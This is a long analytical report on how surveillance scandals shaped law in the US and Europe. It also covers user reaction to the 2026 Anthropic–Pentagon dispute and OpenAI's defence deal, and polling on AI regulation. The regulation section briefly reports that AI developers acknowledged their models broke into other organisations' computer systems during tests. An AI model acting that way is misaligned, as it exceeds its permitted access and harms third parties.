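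Supporters of renewal say letting Section 702 lapse would be dangerous. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. The Office of the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quotes a warning from the country's top military officers that losing it would put American forces at greater risk. EFF and more than 25 other groups want a warrant requirement before renewal, which would protect Americans but not the foreigners the section targets.

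*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees want to restore the section before the new Congress takes office. One route is the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) expects that the incoming Democratic majority would reform the programme if renewal waited until it took office. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include renewal in the defence bill.

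The lapse resulted more from distrust of one appointee than from Snowden's revelations. Party matters here much as it did in the polls about the NSA. Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, voted for the warrant requirement in 2024, under Joe Biden. Asked in 2026, under Trump, whether the law needed more reform, he said it was "a whole different context today", citing the changes made in 2024.

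### Britain, France and Germany write it down

Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled in 2015 that GCHQ had breached the European Convention on Human Rights by using material from the NSA's programmes (Verdict, 2018). The breach occurred because the rules governing this use were secret. The government disclosed some of them during the case, and the tribunal held that the practice was lawful from then on, so the agencies did not have to collect any less.

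Parliament later passed the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, under which the government served its notice on Apple. The Act openly authorises the agencies to intercept communications in bulk and to hack, and it lets ministers require internet providers to record which services each customer connects to and keep the records for a year. In return, a judge as well as a minister must now approve the most intrusive warrants. Ministers had a deadline because a stopgap law on keeping communications records expired at the end of 2016.

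France had started work on its surveillance law much earlier. *Intelligence Reform and the Snowden Paradox* (Tréguer, 2017) traces the law back to a meeting in January 2008, when the head of the foreign intelligence service persuaded President Nicolas Sarkozy to spend €700 million over five years on tapping internet cables. The legal basis was a 1991 law on telephone wiretaps, which exempted radio transmissions from oversight. In July 2008 the government announced that it would legislate. In May 2013, two weeks before the first *Guardian* article, the Socialist politician Jean-Jacques Urvoas published a report warning that France risked losing a case at the European Court of Human Rights because its agencies were acting outside any legal framework.

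The Paris attacks of January 2015 gave the French government an opportunity to legislate. It announced an intelligence bill that month and fast-tracked it, and the National Assembly passed it by 438 votes to 86. The final vote took place on the day France learned that the NSA had spied on its last three presidents, as The Intercept (2015) reported. The law authorised "black boxes", devices that scan internet traffic for patterns suggesting terrorism. It also let agencies collect suspects' metadata in real time and covered the tapping of international cables, which had begun in 2008. An oversight commission gives an opinion on surveillance requests, but the prime minister does not have to follow it.

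German politicians were among the angriest in 2013. They tried and failed to get a "no-spy agreement" with the United States, and sponsored a non-binding resolution on digital privacy at the United Nations. *Outrage without Consequences* (Steiger, Schünemann and Dimmroth, 2017) analysed 287 parliamentary and government documents from the two years after the leaks to find out why the anger led to so little change. Most speakers in parliament favoured freedom over security, but they kept presenting the two as goods to be balanced, which allowed the government to do nothing. When it emerged in 2015 that the NSA had used its partnership with Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, to spy on European targets, Germany suspended cooperation at one site but resumed it in January 2016. That October, parliament passed a law explicitly allowing the BND to monitor foreigners' communications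 abroad.

### Can a scandal end up legalising surveillance?

Tréguer calls this pattern the Snowden paradox. Secret surveillance is convenient for a government as long as nobody can prove it exists. The leaks gave campaigners evidence they could take to court, and European human rights law requires a public and detailed legal basis for such surveillance. Governments could stop the surveillance or legislate for it, and they legislated. But a public debate during the scandal was risky, so the French government denied what it could, kept quiet about the rest and waited until a terrorist attack had changed the public mood. The practices then became ordinary and legal. openDemocracy's *The paradox at the heart of the Snowden revelations* also describes the leaks' effects as paradoxical.

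Tréguer's own chronology suggests that Snowden's leaks mattered less than the name implies. The French government had promised a surveillance law five years before the leaks, after losing earlier cases over telephone tapping. The leaks probably delayed the law, and they gave French privacy groups a reason to organise. Those groups won some safeguards in 2015 but did not change the law's general approach. Nobody can say whether France would have passed a harsher law without them.

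The best reply to Tréguer's argument is that people can challenge a written law in court, as he notes at the end of his article. The strongest evidence came later, from Germany, where a 2016 law was the first statute to cover the BND's surveillance of foreigners abroad. Reporters Without Borders and other complainants, most of them journalists, challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled for them in May 2020 (Federal Constitutional Court, 2020).

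In 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the constitution protects foreigners in other countries, at least against telecommunications surveillance by the Federal Intelligence Service. The government had assumed that it did not. The court found that the law governing this surveillance violated the privacy of telecommunications and the freedom of the press. According to the court's *In their current form, the Federal Intelligence Service's powers to conduct surveillance* (2020), the law failed to restrict surveillance to specific enough purposes, to protect journalists and lawyers, or to provide continuous independent oversight. But the court also held that a properly designed law could authorise surveillance without any suspicion of the people affected, and it let the existing law stand until the end of 2021. *German Federal Constitutional Court demands more oversight on BND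 spying* (erdgeist, 2020), a comment on the website of the hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, observed that mass surveillance could continue. Parliament passed a new version of the law in 2021 with a stronger oversight body.

French courts have intervened in a similar way. The Constitutional Council struck out the clause on international surveillance in July 2015, and parliament replaced it with a second law that autumn. In October 2016 the council struck down the old exemption for radio transmissions, which Tréguer (2016), in *French Constitutional Council Strikes Down "Blank Check" Provision*, describes as a blank cheque for the agencies.

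Both sides of this argument are partly right. Written laws let judges add safeguards that were missing when surveillance was secret. But judges have not used those laws to end bulk surveillance in any of the three countries, and a practice that has survived a constitutional challenge is harder to stop than one the government has not acknowledged.

### How the leaks changed Europe's privacy law

The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in January 2012. The draft required companies to get explicit consent for collecting personal data and set fines of up to 2% of their worldwide income. American technology companies and trade associations lobbied hard against it, with support from the US government, and the committee in charge received more than 3,000 amendments. On 29 May 2013 Jan Albrecht, the Green member steering the law through the European Parliament,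 complained that members were only watering down existing law.

Rossi (2018), in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, argues that the leaks reversed this. He draws on a political science theory that business gets its way when few voters are paying attention. To measure attention, he counted newspaper articles on internet privacy in the five largest EU countries from January 2012 to March 2014 and found that the leaks roughly tripled coverage. Companies that had presented themselves as experts now had to explain their dealings with the NSA. Conservative members who had resisted the law began to demand a clause against American surveillance. In October 2013 the committee approved a stricter text by 48 votes to 1, with three abstentions, and Albrecht was surprised that agreement took only two hours. In March 2014, 621 members of the full parliament voted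 for it.

Kalyanpur and Newman (2019), in *The MNC-Coalition Paradox*, reach a similar conclusion about foreign companies. When an issue attracts attention, EU institutions worry about seeming to serve outsiders, and campaigners can turn an American firm's money and connections against it. *Transnational Policy-Making, Issue Salience, and the Development of Privacy Regulation*, a conference abstract making the same case, describes the test, which used leaked position papers from business groups and covered five main parts of the law. In that test, American firms had the least influence once the issue was prominent.

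This is unusually good evidence that a scandal changed a law, though it covers only one law. The same committee, working on the same text under the same rapporteur, changed direction within five months. Rossi's newspaper count shows that attention rose, but the evidence that attention changed votes comes from the participants' own accounts, and Albrecht and his allies had reason to present their victory as the public's. The final regulation, which the EU adopted in 2016, raised the maximum fine to 4% of worldwide turnover.

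The regulation does not cover national security, which EU treaties leave to member states. John Higgins, who ran the trade association DigitalEurope, complained in 2013 that politicians were using a scandal about governments to regulate companies. He was right about that, and Brussels had the power to regulate only the companies involved in PRISM.

### Data crossing the Atlantic

EU law also forbids companies from sending personal data to a country that does not protect it adequately. Since 2000 an agreement called Safe Harbour had allowed transfers to American companies that promised to follow certain principles. In June 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection regulator that Facebook's promises meant little if the NSA could access the data. The EU's Court of Justice agreed with him in October 2015 and struck down Safe Harbour.

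The EU and the United States agreed on a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016. The court struck that down too, in July 2020, because Section 702 and a related presidential order allowed more surveillance than was strictly necessary, and Europeans had no effective way to challenge it in the United States. Companies could still use standard contracts to transfer data, but they had to check whether the receiving country's law would make those contracts ineffective. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion for transfers that failed this test.

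In October 2022 Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to collect only what was necessary and proportionate, and created a court to review Europeans' complaints. On that basis the European Commission approved a third data-transfer agreement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the agreement. The EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025, and he appealed the next month.

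The Schrems cases limited surveillance more than any European statute did, though indirectly. A European court has no authority over the NSA, but it can cut off data that American companies need, and those companies then press their own government to change. That pressure produced the 2022 executive order, which is weaker than a law because a president can withdraw it alone.

### California and Cambridge Analytica

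Alastair Mactaggart, a California property developer, began a campaign for a state privacy law in 2017, before most people had heard of Cambridge Analytica. California lets citizens put a law directly to voters if they gather enough signatures. Facebook gave $200,000 to the campaign against his proposal but withdrew its support in April 2018, weeks after the scandal broke. Mactaggart's campaign submitted more than 600,000 signatures.

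He offered to withdraw the proposal if the legislature passed an acceptable law by 28 June, the last day to change the ballot. Companies disliked the bill but preferred it to the vote, since a legislature can amend its own law much more easily than one that voters have passed. Both chambers approved it unanimously on the last day. The law lets Californians find out what a company has collected about them, have it deleted and forbid its sale. Its text cites Cambridge Analytica among the reasons for passing it.

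### Spyware

The Pegasus scandal led to quicker action, but none of it was legislation. In November 2021, less than four months after the Pegasus Project began publishing, the US Commerce Department put NSO on a list of foreign firms to which American companies may not sell technology without a licence. In March 2023, Biden signed an order barring federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatens US security or that foreign governments have used against journalists and activists. Agencies may still build their own spyware or buy it from vendors that pass this test.

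Both measures have proved weaker than they looked. American investors bought control of NSO in October 2025, while it was still on the list. The Biden administration had paused a $2 million contract between ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, and Paragon, another spyware company founded in Israel, to check whether it complied with the order. The Trump administration let the contract go ahead in August 2025. It did not have to repeal the order, which lets the government itself judge a vendor's risks.

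### What was waiting when the scandal broke

In most of these cases somebody had prepared the ground before the public became angry.

| Legal result | Scandal before it | Effect | What was already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| US surveillance act, 1978 | Church Committee | Limits and authorises | A question the Supreme Court left open in 1972 |
| USA FREEDOM Act, 2015 | Snowden | Limits, adds disclosure | Expiry of Section 215, a court case |
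| French intelligence law, 2015 | Snowden | Authorises | A plan announced in 2008 |
| Investigatory Powers Act, 2016 | Snowden | Authorises, adds judges' approval | Expiry of a stopgap law |
| German BND law, 2016 | Snowden | Authorises | Surveillance with no statute behind it |
| GDPR, 2016 | Snowden | Limits companies | A draft from 2012 |
| Schrems judgments, 2015 and 2020 | Snowden | Limit data transfers | An existing EU rule on transfers |
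| California privacy act, 2018 | Cambridge Analytica | Limits companies, adds disclosure | A ballot proposal from 2017 |
| Blacklisting of NSO, 2021 | Pegasus | Limits one vendor | An existing trade blacklist |
| US spyware order, 2023 | Pegasus | Limits purchases | Nothing comparable |

The likely reason is that public attention lasts for months while drafting a law usually takes years, so a scandal mostly helps people who already have a draft. Brookings (2026) suggests that the Snowden disclosures were probably the last time surveillance powers were a mainstream topic in the United States. An expiry date helps because supporters of the existing law must find a majority to keep it, whereas normally its opponents must find one to change it. Courts must decide a case even after public attention fades, which is how a complaint from 2013 could bring down an agreement in 2020.

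Some privacy bill is nearly always pending in a legislature, so it is easy to find one after a scandal has led to a law. The theory that a waiting bill makes the difference is more useful if it also explains why some scandals lead to no law. Cambridge Analytica is a good test because California passed a law within three months of the scandal, while Congress passed none. Senators introduced privacy bills in April 2018, when Zuckerberg had just testified before them, so Congress had both draft legislation and public attention. None of those bills became law. In 2022 a broader bill cleared a House committee by 53 votes to 2 but never reached the floor. Congress faced no immediate consequences for letting these bills die, whereas California's legislators had a deadline after which the decision would pass to the voters. A waiting bill is therefore not enough, and a deadline or a court that forces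 a decision seems to matter more.

In France, *Le Monde* reported on 4 July 2013 that the foreign intelligence service was collecting communications on a huge scale, much as the NSA was. Tréguer thinks the report could have started a scandal aimed at French agencies, but it exaggerated, and officials easily dismissed it. Within weeks Parliament had a military planning bill that could have been used to limit surveillance, but security officials were the ones who knew how to use it, and that October the Senate used it to widen the agencies' access to metadata. Human rights groups noticed only after an association of internet companies objected, about six weeks later, and they were too late to stop it.

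This pattern is plausible but untested, since it rests on about ten cases, most of them from the same two scandals. The Section 702 lapse of 2026 adds to it. The power had survived every renewal since Snowden exposed it, but it lapsed because of a deadline and a dispute over one appointment, without any new revelation about the programme.

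## How did users react when an AI developer was tied to surveillance?

On 27 February 2026, the US government barred Anthropic from federal work after the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The same day, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. The number of people in the US deleting the ChatGPT app roughly quadrupled overnight, and Anthropic's Claude topped Apple's US download chart. OpenAI changed its contract within three days. But ChatGPT kept growing, and by June a billion people were using its app each month.

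The dispute was about what a contract would allow. Unlike in the earlier scandals, nobody had revealed any surveillance. The terms OpenAI published covered the Pentagon's use of its models and did not mention access to what customers type into ChatGPT.

### The terms Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

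On 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic's chief executive publicly refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also thought current models were too unreliable for weapons that select and attack targets without a human. He supported lawful foreign intelligence work, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and said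 it was free to choose another supplier.

The Pentagon denied wanting either use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. He called use for "all lawful purposes" a "simple, common-sense request", Breaking Defense reported. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and said an Anthropic executive had questioned its use in one. The Pentagon's principle was that the law and elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use their tools.

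Parnell was describing illegal surveillance, but Amodei was mostly worried about surveillance that is legal. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would not have addressed his concern.

President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation a little over an hour later. Courts have since disagreed about the designation. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it.

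In September an appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority also held that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's opinions on regulation. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

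### OpenAI's deal and its amendment

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gave two reasons for the deal. The company thought the US military needed strong AI models because potential adversaries were adopting them, and it wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and AI developers. It asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and said it opposed the designation of Anthropic.

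OpenAI's three red lines ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It argued that it could enforce them better than Anthropic could, because its models would run only in the cloud, behind safety filters it controlled, with its own security-cleared staff involved. The California court's findings partly support this, since Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon existed only on paper and the company could not see how the military was using Claude. OpenAI's arrangement therefore seems to give the supplier more technical control than Anthropic had, which is in tension with the Pentagon's objection to a supplier having a veto.

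The contract restricted surveillance less than the red lines did. It allowed "all lawful purposes" and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Because the text mentioned only private information, the Pentagon could still have used location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). Amodei had objected to the same gap in the law two days earlier.

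After a weekend of criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Michael to rework the contract. On 2 March OpenAI published a new clause that barred the Pentagon from "intentionally" using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, explicitly including tracking people with commercially acquired data. OpenAI said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

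Altman told employees that the company should not have rushed the announcement and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Amodei had called the safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo. After the memo leaked, he apologised for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). A Pentagon official told Axios that the amendment proved the dispute with Anthropic had never been about mass surveillance.

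The new clause is still open to interpretation because it prohibits "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, and the government does not consider its collection of Americans' messages under Section 702 to be either. According to The Intercept (2026), OpenAI's muddled explanations raised more questions about how far it would go for the government.

### The first weekend

Apple and Google do not publish how many people delete an app, so the evidence comes from Sensor Tower, a market research firm that sells estimates of app use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday 28 February, to about four times Friday's number. Over the four days to 3 March, uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous 30 days.

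The firm gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could involve a large or a small share of users. If one user in a thousand normally deletes the app each day, for example, four days at triple that rate would remove an extra 0.8% of users. People who delete the app can also keep using ChatGPT in a browser, or reinstall the app the next week.

| Change from the day before, US (Lee) | ChatGPT | Claude |
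|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Friday 27 February | +14% | +37% |
| Downloads, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +51% |
| Downloads, Sunday 1 March | −5% | Not given |
| Daily users, Friday 27 February | Not given | +12% |
| Daily users, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +5% |
| Daily users, Sunday 1 March | −5% | +8% |

ChatGPT's daily users fell by about 17% between Friday and Sunday, but they were only 2% below the previous week's level. Most of the weekend fall was probably because fewer people work or study at weekends. Visits to the ChatGPT website were down 17% from the week before. But Lee dates the earlier week to 23 February, which was a Monday. If the comparison was between a Sunday and a Monday, both weekly figures exaggerate the loss.

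Online reviews are another example of a large percentage increase from a small base. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose 775% on Saturday, 100% on Sunday and 480% on Monday, to just over 5,000. Working backwards, there were only about 50 on Friday and 430 on Saturday.

Claude's gains were larger in percentage terms. Its US downloads doubled in two days, and on 2 March they passed ChatGPT's for the first time. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's. Claude's daily US users rose by about 27% over the three days in the table. If the same ratio holds for daily US users, ChatGPT would have lost less than half a per cent of them even if all of Claude's extra users had come from ChatGPT.

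Claude was also rising in Apple's US store before the dispute came to a head, from 124th on 28 January to the twenties by 22 February. Fortune (2026) reported that its free active users had grown by more than 60% since the start of the year, a period mostly before the Pentagon's deadline. Lee also mentions a new feature that made switching easier by importing what another assistant remembers about a user.

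Google had no part in that week's negotiations, so its Gemini chatbot can serve as a rough comparison. Gemini's US downloads rose 9% while ChatGPT's fell, which means the fall was not due to a general loss of interest in chatbots. The comparison is only rough because some people leaving ChatGPT may have moved to Gemini.

The timing is good evidence that the deal drove people to act, but surveillance was only one possible reason. Protesters also objected to autonomous weapons and to Trump. The boycott campaign QuitGPT told people that "ChatGPT took Trump's killer robot deal", a slogan that doesn't mention surveillance. American strikes on Iran also began that Saturday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*, and may have made any military contract less popular. Sensor Tower's figures can't separate these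 motives.

Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who runs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told the Associated Press that no company had done more than Anthropic to exaggerate what the technology could do. She put half the blame on Anthropic for the hype and half on the Pentagon for firing the people who would have advised against misusing the technology.

### From March to June

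The protest faded gradually. ChatGPT uninstalls were 413% higher in March 2026 than in March 2025, and 132% higher in April than a year earlier, according to Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). Some of that increase reflects growth in ChatGPT's monthly app users, which rose 62% in the year to June. Adjusted for that growth, uninstalls per user were roughly three times the previous year's rate in March and 1.4 times in April. Competition may have contributed as much to the April increase as the protest over the Pentagon did.

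QuitGPT's website claimed that 4 million people had joined its boycott. Nobody has verified that figure, and joining does not prove that someone stopped using ChatGPT. Even if all of them had left, they would have equaled 0.4% of the billion people using the app by June. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports that ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users faster than any previous app.

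ChatGPT's share of AI assistant users fell from more than half at the start of the year to 46.4% by 31 May, when Gemini had 27.7% and Claude had 10.3%, according to Pearl (2026), in *ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half of the AI Assistant Market*. ChatGPT's user numbers rose, but its rivals were growing faster.

The Pentagon deal probably explains little of that decline. Gemini was the largest rival, and people who left ChatGPT on principle had little reason to choose it, since Google also signed a deal with the Pentagon in 2026. Claude's monthly users grew by 640% in a year, but Meta AI's grew by 973%, despite Meta's record with Facebook users' data. Both started with far fewer users than ChatGPT. Abe Yousef, an analyst at Sensor Tower, credited the rivals' growth to better models and more positive market sentiment, which could include goodwill from the dispute.

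OpenAI had other problems. It began showing advertisements in ChatGPT early in the year, and Anthropic mocked them in a Super Bowl commercial weeks before the Pentagon dispute. Its growth was also falling short before the boycott, as it had missed an internal target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. The published reports give the share only at the start of the year and at the end of May, so a monthly series would be needed to show whether the decline sped up after February.

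### Private chats in 2025

ChatGPT's users had more direct reasons to worry about their own privacy in 2025. In May a US judge hearing *The New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs, including those that users had deleted. The order covered most consumer accounts, but not those of large businesses and universities. OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users. The duty to keep new logs ended in September.

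At the end of July, journalists found thousands of ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. Users had created links to share the chats and ticked a box that made them discoverable, apparently often without realising that strangers might find them. Some of the chats were about health or personal relationships. OpenAI quickly removed the option and worked with search engines to take the conversations down.

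Neither episode visibly reduced the use of ChatGPT. OpenAI reported about 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, 700 million in August and 800 million in October. Growth that fast could easily hide some departures, and there seems to be no published count of uninstalls for either episode. Still, the exposure of users' own conversations appears to have provoked much less protest than a military contract that did not involve them. One likely reason is that in 2026 users had someone obvious to blame and an obvious alternative, whereas in 2025 a judge had imposed the logging order and users had ticked the box themselves.

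### When a rival is one download away

Facebook may have kept nearly all its users in 2018 because they had no good alternative. ChatGPT's users could switch to Claude or Gemini, which do much the same job, have free versions, and don't require users' friends to join too. Within days, people were sharing guides to deleting a ChatGPT account and moving to Claude.

Because users could switch easily, the protest showed up in a rival's figures, which had not happened with Facebook. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) noted that the long-term benefit to Anthropic was unclear. Most ChatGPT users stayed even though leaving was easy, so a lack of alternatives cannot fully explain why people stay with a company after a scandal. Habit and accumulated chat history may also matter, and many users may have approved of the deal or never heard of it. The comparison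 is limited because Facebook's users learned that a company had misused their own data, while ChatGPT's users learned about a military contract.

The protest affected OpenAI's conduct more clearly than its number of users. The company rewrote its surveillance terms after one weekend, when its daily US users were about 2% below the previous week's. Google had acted just as early after Snowden's leaks. OpenAI also faced pressure from employees. Altman had to explain the deal to his own staff, and in mid-March employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

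## Does losing trust in AI developers raise support for regulation?

Most Americans already wanted more regulation of AI before the summer of 2026, when Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Between December 2025 and October 2026, the share wanting more regulation rose from 60% to 66%. The share who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress tripled from 7% to 21%, with most of that rise coming after August. Losing trust in AI developers may therefore affect how much people care about regulation more than whether they support it. The polls can't isolate the effect of the break-ins, because an election campaign was under way and AI companies' own leaders were calling for a slowdown in the same weeks.

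### Why distrust might make people want regulation

Someone who stops trusting a company has a reason to want it supervised, but the supervisor is usually the government, which many people don't trust either. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) proposes a model to explain why people who think their government is corrupt still want more of it. In the model, this is a sensible choice.

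In the model, families raise their children to be either honest or dishonest. Anyone can then start a business, which produces something worth between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only businesses with dishonest owners harm others, for example through pollution or dangerous goods. Each of these businesses costs society an amount *e*, which is greater than 1, so it always does more harm than good.

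In one model, people vote on whether officials should control who may open a business. The officials come from the same population and can't tell honest applicants from dishonest ones, so honest officials refuse everyone, while dishonest ones admit anyone who pays a bribe. The most profitable bribe is 1/2, because a higher one would put off too many applicants. Honest owners refuse to pay. Under regulation, a business therefore opens only when a dishonest owner who expects to produce more than 1/2 meets a dishonest official.

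Let *u* be the share of dishonest people. Leaving out a tiny bonus that the model gives honest owners, the total value to society is:

- without regulation: 1/2 − *u* × *e*
- with regulation: *u*² × (3/4 − *e*) / 2

The 1/2 in the first line is the average output of a business. The *u*² in the second line is the chance that a dishonest owner meets a dishonest official. If *e* is 2, for example, the results are:

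| Share of dishonest people | Value without regulation | Value with regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| About 27% | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.16 |
| 100% | −1.50 | −0.63 |

When few people are dishonest, regulation mostly blocks useful businesses. Once more than about 27% are dishonest, people are better off with regulation even though many officials take bribes, because, as the economists put it, "Government is bad, but business is worse." Even in the last row, where every official is corrupt, the bribe keeps out the less productive half of the harmful businesses.

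"Regulation and Distrust" (Aghion, Algan, Cahuc and Shleifer, 2010) tested whether countries with less trust regulate more. It compared the number of steps needed to open a business in 57 countries in 1999 with the share of people who thought you need to be very careful in dealing with others, using World Values Survey answers from 1981 to 2003. Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in steps between countries. Where ten percentage points more people had no confidence at all in major companies, opening a business took about 16% more steps, after allowing for income, education and population. The link did not hold among poor countries, partly because some former communist countries combined low trust with light regulation.

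The comparison of individuals within the same country is closer to the question of AI developers. People with no confidence in major companies scored about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale of wanting the government to take more responsibility. For people with no confidence in civil servants, the difference was 0.03 points, which chance could easily produce. Distrust of officials didn't cancel out distrust of companies, but the effect of distrusting companies was small. And the question was whether people should provide for themselves or the government should provide for them, which has more to do with welfare than with supervising companies.

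All these results are correlations, and in the model regulation also affects trust. Aghion and colleagues accept that their evidence is consistent with distrust causing demand for regulation but does not prove it. The distrust they measured is also a general outlook that people learn at home and may keep for life, whereas a scandal changes opinions of one industry within weeks. Their data do not show that such a change has the same effect.

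### Why distrust of government might lower support

The political scientist Marc Hetherington's conclusion seems to contradict theirs. In *Why Trust Matters* (2005), he argued that Americans' falling trust in government since the 1960s had reduced their support for government programmes, especially those that ask people to make sacrifices for others, such as aid to the poor. The effect was weak for programmes that benefit nearly everyone, such as Social Security pensions.

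That distinction partly reconciles the two findings. Rules for AI developers cost most voters nothing directly, because the companies have to comply with them. Distrust of government should therefore matter less for these rules than for welfare spending. It could matter more if people came to believe the rules would raise prices or deprive them of useful products.

Americans' views on AI fit this account. In a spring 2025 Ipsos poll, 31% of Americans said they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in 30 countries, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review by Stanford University's HAI institute. The average was 54%, and Singapore's share was 81%. Pew found more trust that spring, with 44% of Americans trusting the government to regulate AI effectively and 47% not trusting it. Even so, most Americans want more regulation, 66% in October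 2026 according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a progressive polling project, which may have influenced its choice of questions.

If the Ipsos figure still held in October, at least 35% of Americans wanted more regulation without trusting the government to do it responsibly. The 66% who wanted more regulation and the 69% who didn't express that trust add up to 135%, so at least 35% must belong to both groups. Some of these people may want a body outside the government to do the regulating.

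### How much trust was left to lose

AI companies had little public trust by autumn 2026. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, and 3% had a lot. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants. But YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found tobacco and gambling firms far more unpopular.

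Much of this distrust predates the break-ins. In December 2025, 18% of British adults told YouGov that they trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions, and 75% were concerned that AI could threaten humanity. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) ranked AI tenth for distrust among the 198 brand categories tracked by the market research firm Morning Consult, after adjusting for how well people knew the brands. The report appeared in May, two months before Anthropic's first disclosure. Trust in the AI industry had peaked in October 2025 and then softened, while reported use of AI kept rising.

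Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows a similar decline. Each year Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The share who trusted them at least somewhat rose for two years to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27% in 2026. Among adults under 30 it fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. The question covers every business that uses AI, such as a bank with a chatbot, so it measures opinion of AI developers only indirectly.

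A scandal can only reduce trust that people already have. After Cambridge Analytica, many of the Facebook users who reported no lasting change had little trust in the company beforehand. If 24% of Americans have some or a lot of trust in AI leaders, even a scandal that halved that share would change the answers of only about one person in eight.

Party politics also affects opinions of AI companies, as it did opinions of the NSA. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of companies' reputations, OpenAI's score in 2024 was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By May 2026 the gap was 12 points (Axios, 2026). Democrats had become more sceptical of the industry over those two years, during which Trump returned to the White House. Some of their distrust may therefore be distrust of the president's allies, and it could ease under a Democratic president. But Gallup found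 that trust fell most among Republicans in 2026, from 41% to 35%, though they remained the most trusting group.

### How much support there already was

Support for regulation was high in every poll that autumn, but the level depended on the question. Navigator found that 66% wanted more regulation, including majorities of Democrats (74%), independents (56%) and Republicans (61%), while 12% wanted less. A Harvard CAPS/Harris survey found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026). Quinnipiac found that 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, while 9% opposed it, and that 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI.

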